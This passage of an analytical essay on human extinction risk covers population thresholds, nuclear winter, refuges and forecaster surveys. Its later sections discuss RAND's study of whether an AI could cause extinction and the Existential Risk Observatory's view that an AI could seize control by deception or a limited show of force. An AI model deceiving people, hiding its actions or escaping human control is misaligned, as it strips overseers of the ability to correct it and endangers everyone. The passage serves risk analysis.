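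Cotton-Barratt and colleagues set aside the possibility that a disaster reaches everyone by chance, because that would take extraordinary bad luck. In an accident, there is also usually nobody trying to kill the survivors. An accidental extinction would therefore have to happen through something that is everywhere, through people's own movements, or through lasting damage to their habitat or abilities. Most accidents involve none of these. Even an epidemic, which travels with people, tends to run short of new people to infect before it has infected everyone.

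### How few people could start again

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, but he does not give the assumptions behind this figure. Other estimates range from about a hundred to several thousand people, partly because they are for different dangers.

One danger is inbreeding. In each generation, a group with N breeding adults loses about 1/(2N) of its genetic variety. After t generations, the share that remains is:

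(1 − 1/(2N))ᵗ

With 10 breeding adults, a group keeps 60 per cent of its genetic variety after ten generations. With 50 it keeps 90 per cent, and with 500 it keeps 99 per cent. In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed 50 breeding adults as the minimum for avoiding serious inbreeding in the short term, and 500 for keeping enough variety to adapt in the long term. A population with 500 breeding adults might number about 1,500 once children and old people are included. These figures for lost variety apply to a group that stays the same size. If a group grows quickly, most of the loss happens in the first few generations.

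Small groups can also die out through bad luck, such as a failed harvest or a generation with few girls. Traill and colleagues (2007) combined published estimates for 212 species and found that a population typically needed about 4,200 individuals to have a high chance of surviving. The figure may be too high for people, who, unlike wild animals, can store grain and plan marriages.

Some of the lowest estimates of how many people a population needs to survive come from research on space travel. Marin and Beluffi (2018) simulated a voyage of 6,300 years and found that a crew of 98 could stay healthy if they followed strict rules about who had children with whom. Salotti (2020) compared the work needed to stay alive on Mars with the hours settlers would have for it, and estimated a minimum of 110 people. Both estimates depend on more cooperation and preparation than survivors of a sudden catastrophe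 would probably have.

The history of Pitcairn Island in the South Pacific gives some support to the low estimates. Nine mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* settled there in 1790 with fewer than twenty Polynesian men and women. Violence and illness killed all but one of the men within about ten years, yet the island had nearly 200 inhabitants by 1856. However, the settlers were lucky to have a good climate and crops, and ships began to call again in 1808. An earlier Polynesian population had vanished from Pitcairn centuries before, possibly because it lost its trade with a larger island.

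Even 4,200 people would be only one in two million of those now alive, but they would have to be close enough to find each other. If one person in 10,000 survived at random, a city of 5 million would have about 500 survivors, while most villages would have none. Remote communities that survived together would have a much better start because they would already have families, tools and some way of getting food.

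Having many such communities also raises the chance that at least one survives. If each had a 90 per cent chance of dying out, and their fates were independent, the chance that 50 communities all died out would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. That chance would be far higher if a single cause struck all of them in the same way.

### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three layers of defence against extinction. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps it from growing to a global scale. Resilience keeps some people alive and able to recover after a global catastrophe. Failures of prevention and response correspond to step 3 of the fragility argument, and a failure of resilience corresponds to step 4.

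A given danger causes extinction only if it gets past all three layers, so its probability is a product:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the danger causes a catastrophe at all, g is the chance that the catastrophe becomes global if it starts, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. Suppose, purely for illustration, that c is 10 per cent, g is 20 per cent and e is 5 per cent:

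0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

Halving any of the three probabilities halves the result. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise spending money on whichever probability it can halve the most times. If a large asteroid hit the Earth, for example, the damage would be global almost at once, so little could reduce g. Money would do more good spent on deflecting the asteroid or on securing food for afterwards.

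Estimating each layer separately makes the calculation badly wrong when a single cause can weaken all the layers. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a great war that ends cooperation between governments, ruins laboratories and uses up food stocks. The figures in this table are also invented, but their averages match those in the first calculation.

| | No such war (90% likely) | Such a war (10% likely) | Average |
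|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting past prevention | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Chance of getting past response | 15% | 65% | 20% |
| Chance of getting past resilience | 1% | 41% | 5% |
| Chance of extinction | 0.0075% | 14.7% | 1.5% |

The average chance of extinction is now about 1 in 68, nearly 15 times higher than before, although each layer is just as strong on average. Almost all the risk comes from the case where all the layers are weak at once. The formula is still correct, because g and e are the chances of failure *given* that the earlier layers have failed. More than half of the catastrophes in this example start during the war, so the correct value of g is 42.5 per cent instead of 20.

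Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such causes risk factors, which need not threaten extinction by themselves. A regional war can make governments less willing to cooperate, and growing specialization can leave people less able to manage alone. The researchers compare these causes to the events that led to the deadliest accident in aviation, the 1977 collision of two airliners on a runway in Tenerife. An attack on another airport had diverted so many flights there that parked aircraft blocked the usual route to the runway, and pilots had to taxi along the runway itself.

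A technology could be a risk factor too. If one AI system ran the factories, farms and communications that people would need in an emergency, its failure would remove several defences at once. A global catastrophe that leaves many survivors could also be a risk factor, because it could weaken their defences against a later disaster. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of a world so damaged by nuclear war that nobody can organize a mission to divert an asteroid.

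### Famine after a nuclear war

Nuclear war is a good test case for whether people could survive a sudden change to the whole planet, although the fragility argument leaves war aside. According to the theory of nuclear winter, which scientists developed in the 1980s, burning cities would send soot above the clouds that would normally wash it out. The soot would spread around the world and block sunlight, so crops would fail even in countries that took no part in the war.

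ÓhÉigeartaigh cites estimates by Xia and colleagues (2022) that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. In the larger war, 150 million tonnes of soot reach the upper atmosphere, and three or four years later crops provide about 90 per cent fewer calories than normal. The climate effects are strongest in the first few years and last about a decade.

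Xia and colleagues studied countries that had 6.7 billion people in 2010. In the larger war, nuclear explosions kill 360 million people directly, and 5.3 billion have no food by the end of the second year. That leaves about a billion people. A rough check gives a similar answer, since a tenth of the world's normal cereal supply has enough calories for about 1.4 billion people.

These figures assume that countries stop trading food and that each feeds as many of its own people as it can. Real governments might distribute food less efficiently, and fighting over it could kill many more people. Still, a billion survivors would be more than a thousand times as many as would remain if 99.99 per cent of people died. If Xia and colleagues are right, nuclear winter would be the worst catastrophe in history, but it would not cause extinction unless something else also went wrong.

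ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Reisner and colleagues predict less soot than other researchers do, spread less widely, and therefore milder effects. Critics replied that Reisner's team had modelled an area with too little to burn. The severity of the effects depends on how many buildings catch fire, how much of their material turns into soot and how high the heat carries it, and nobody can test this on a real city.

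The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) identifies the fires and their emissions, and the responses of ecosystems and societies, as among the most uncertain parts of the sequence. The National Academies recommend that US agencies support projects in which teams compare their models. The assessment leaves out radioactive fallout, so it does not estimate all of a war's effects. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as divided on the effects.

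Newer work on crops mostly supports the severe estimates, if that much soot reaches the upper atmosphere. In 2025 a team at Pennsylvania State University led by Yuning Shi simulated maize harvests after nuclear wars of different sizes. The worst case, with 165 million tonnes of soot, reduced the world's harvest by 80 per cent, and damage to the ozone layer could raise the loss to 87 per cent. The harvest took 7 to 12 years to recover. But the team assumed the amount of soot, so their result cannot settle the dispute with Reisner.

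### Islands and emergency foods

Nuclear winter would affect some places much less than others. Most of the likely targets are in the northern hemisphere, and the sea keeps islands from cooling as fast as the middle of a continent. In the largest war that Xia and colleagues modelled, Australia could still feed its people, because wheat makes up much of its food supply and would grow comparatively well there.

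*Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* reports that a nuclear winter could cool New Zealand by up to 5 °C, and cites estimates that the country's crop yields would fall by 8 to 61 per cent. The paper also includes a case with no nuclear winter, because the models disagree so much. Even after a 61 per cent loss, a country would have enough food if it normally grows more than 2.6 times what its people eat. New Zealand probably does, because it exports most of its farm produce.

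Growing enough food would also depend on supplies from abroad. *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, which calculates how many people a New Zealand city could feed from land in and around it, mentions water, fertilizer, farm chemicals and expertise as further limits. New Zealand imports nearly all of its oil, so its farmers would have to ration diesel or make their own fuel. Refugees might also arrive from hungrier countries. These problems could greatly reduce the number of survivors but would be unlikely to kill all five million New Zealanders.

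Some foods need little or no sunlight. Researchers have suggested growing seaweed, making sugar from wood and feeding gas to edible bacteria, as well as moving hardy crops closer to the equator. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* describes work on such "resilient foods" by ALLFED, an organization that studies how to feed people after disasters. It calls for field trials under conditions like those of a nuclear winter, which suggests that practical experience is limited.

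Emergency foods could save billions of lives if factories and ships still worked. They matter less to the chance of extinction, because a few thousand people could live on stored grain, fish or a small area of crops. Even an asteroid like the one that struck 66 million years ago might leave survivors. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Ord considers the risk of extinction from such an impact high, while Salotti and some others think people would survive somewhere.

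### RAND's three scenarios

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND study by Vermeer, working with an engineer and a mathematician, tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They tried to disprove it by working out whether an AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate manipulation, leaving aside whether it would want to.

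Nuclear weapons seemed insufficient to cause human extinction. According to Scientific American, RAND concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, it could not target everyone, contaminate all the farmland or produce as much ash as the impact that killed the dinosaurs. A researcher named Geist told The Debrief much the same, but added that a country could probably build an arsenal capable of causing extinction if it really wanted to.

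RAND considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle for an AI trying to cause extinction this way would be reaching communities that isolated themselves once they understood the danger. In a passage quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND said it could neither determine whether this scenario was likely nor rule it out.

Climate manipulation came closest to disproving the hypothesis. RAND expected people to survive ordinary climate change, if necessary by moving toward the poles, but deliberate heating on a large enough scale could leave them nowhere to go. According to The Sociable, RAND called this a true extinction threat but found it unclear what AI would contribute to it.

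Vermeer says that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

He adds that developers might create such an AI, perhaps without meaning to. But he insists that none of the scenarios "could happen by accident". If that were true of every possible scenario, the fragility argument would be wrong.

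The claim that extinction would require intent is convincing for nuclear weapons and pathogens, where somebody would have to pursue the last survivors. It is less convincing for a change to the whole climate. According to The Sociable, RAND's reason for applying it to climate was that anyone heating the planet on this scale would have to hide it from people, which nobody does unintentionally. This assumes people could stop the heating if they noticed. An AI that people could no longer stop would not need to hide anything. It would not need to aim for extinction either, because the waste heat from its industry might be enough to cause it.

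RAND studied three ways of attacking people, but not the side effects of an AI with other aims, which are the subject of the Human Fragility Argument. The study is good evidence that killing everyone with weapons would be very hard. It is much weaker evidence about whether people would survive machines that gradually take over the land or warm the planet while doing something else.

### Whether losing control would be enough

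The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, argued that RAND had used the wrong threshold. Those who take power by force seldom kill everyone. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI might likewise take control after a limited show of force, or by deceiving people, and could then bring about extinction by any means and over any length of time.

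There is a good objection to the conclusion that AI poses little risk because people are hard to kill quickly. Communities that hide from a pandemic for five years are safe only if no one outside is still looking for them in year fifty. A lasting loss of control to AI would also undermine both response and resilience, since people could neither correct the damage nor freely rebuild.

But unlimited time does not explain why everyone would die. During the occupation of the Netherlands, the Germans and their collaborators murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews because they had set out to do so, while most other Dutch people survived. Rulers with control can kill the people they want to kill, but for an AI that does not want to kill anyone, the argument works only if a side effect of its actions, such as the loss of farmland, eventually becomes fatal. If the AI stopped expanding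 or left people enough land, they might live under its control for a very long time.

The Observatory also complained that RAND had no good reason to assume a future AI would limit itself to three methods. The complaint is fair, because an AI much more capable than people might find methods that nobody has thought of. However, this possibility makes the risk harder to estimate and isn't by itself a reason to think the risk is high.

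### Shocks that pass and changes that last

RAND and the Observatory disagree partly because they are considering different kinds of disaster. Being widely scattered protects people well against a temporary shock, because survivors need only last until the sunlight returns or the epidemic ends, and then they can spread out again.

A refuge for surviving a global catastrophe could be fairly simple. An adult who needs 2,100 kilocalories a day could get them from 0.6 kilograms of grain. A thousand people would need about 2,200 tonnes for ten years, less than a tenth of what an ordinary grain ship carries. They would also need water, vitamins, medicine, fuel and a way to get along with each other, which might be harder to provide than the grain.

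Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite two opinions on whether to build refuges. The philosopher Karim Jebari has proposed underground refuges that are isolated, self-sufficient and always occupied. Nick Beckstead argued that these would add only a little protection because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide some. Beckstead's argument is good for disasters that spare remote places, but submarines are a poor substitute for a refuge in longer disasters because they carry food for only a few months and their crews are mostly men.

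If survival conditions never recover, a refuge has to replace what the outside world used to provide, for as long as its people and their descendants live. Suppose that each refuge has a 1 per cent chance of failing in any year, that failures are independent, and that nobody can found a new refuge. These are invented figures, but the effect of time is large:

| Years people must stay inside | Chance that one refuge lasts | Chance that at least one of ten lasts |
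|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | More than 99.99% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 300 | 5% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.04% |

Ten refuges would almost certainly outlast a nuclear winter, but they would almost certainly fail if people had to stay inside for a thousand years. Skilled people might improve their chances by repairing their refuge or building more. But whatever ruined the outside might also make failures more common, and the refuges would probably share some weaknesses.

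A lasting change to the planet would cause extinction only if it left no place where people could support themselves. Carbon dioxide would keep the planet warm for many centuries, but people could live in the regions that stayed cool enough. Mirror bacteria that persisted in soil nearly everywhere might come close to leaving no such place, as might heat from machines that nobody could switch off. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that settlements on other planets could eventually protect people from a disaster that covered the whole Earth. No such settlement exists, and any new one would depend on supplies from Earth for a long time.

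The fragility argument is much stronger for lasting changes than for sudden ones. But people have more time to respond to slow changes, as they did to the loss of ozone, so the most dangerous change would be one that happens too fast to stop and lasts longer than survivors could hold out.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasters also treat catastrophe and extinction as very different outcomes. In an informal survey of experts at a conference in Oxford in 2008, the median estimate for human extinction before 2100 was 19 per cent. Participants gave nuclear wars a 10 per cent chance of killing at least a billion people and a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction. For superintelligent AI, both figures were 5 per cent. Most participants seem to have thought that if AI killed a billion people, it would probably kill everyone else too.

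The Forecasting Research Institute asked for both probabilities in a much larger tournament in 2022. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) compares the answers of 80 experts with those of 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. It defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, which includes some outcomes from which humanity might recover. The table gives the median estimates for the period to 2100.

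| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 9% | 1% | 20% | 6% |
| AI | 2.1% | 0.4% | 12% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.07% | 8% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3% | 1% |

Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe gives a rough estimate of how likely forecasters thought a catastrophe was to kill almost everyone, though medians from separate questions do not combine exactly. For nuclear weapons, the result is about 1 in 55 among superforecasters and 1 in 15 among experts. For AI, it is about 1 in 5 and 1 in 4, respectively. The higher figures for AI fit the distinction between a temporary shock and a lasting change, since an AI that nobody could control might keep affecting people indefinitely. But forecasters may also have been thinking of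 an AI that killed people deliberately, so the figures are not estimates of accidental extinction.

For engineered pathogens, the ratio is about 1 in 80 among superforecasters but 1 in 3 among experts. The two groups therefore disagreed far more about whether anyone would survive a catastrophe than about whether one would happen. Neither group has a track record of predicting extinctions, and success at forecasting elections or wars a year ahead may not carry over to events that have never happened. The forecasts are also four years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

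Newer surveys often combine extinction with other outcomes, which the fragility argument has to treat separately. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a 2024 paper by Grace and colleagues, who surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers. Depending on how the question was worded, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents put the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad at 10 per cent or more. A respondent who expected people to survive for ever under the control of machines could have given the same answer as one who expected everyone to die.
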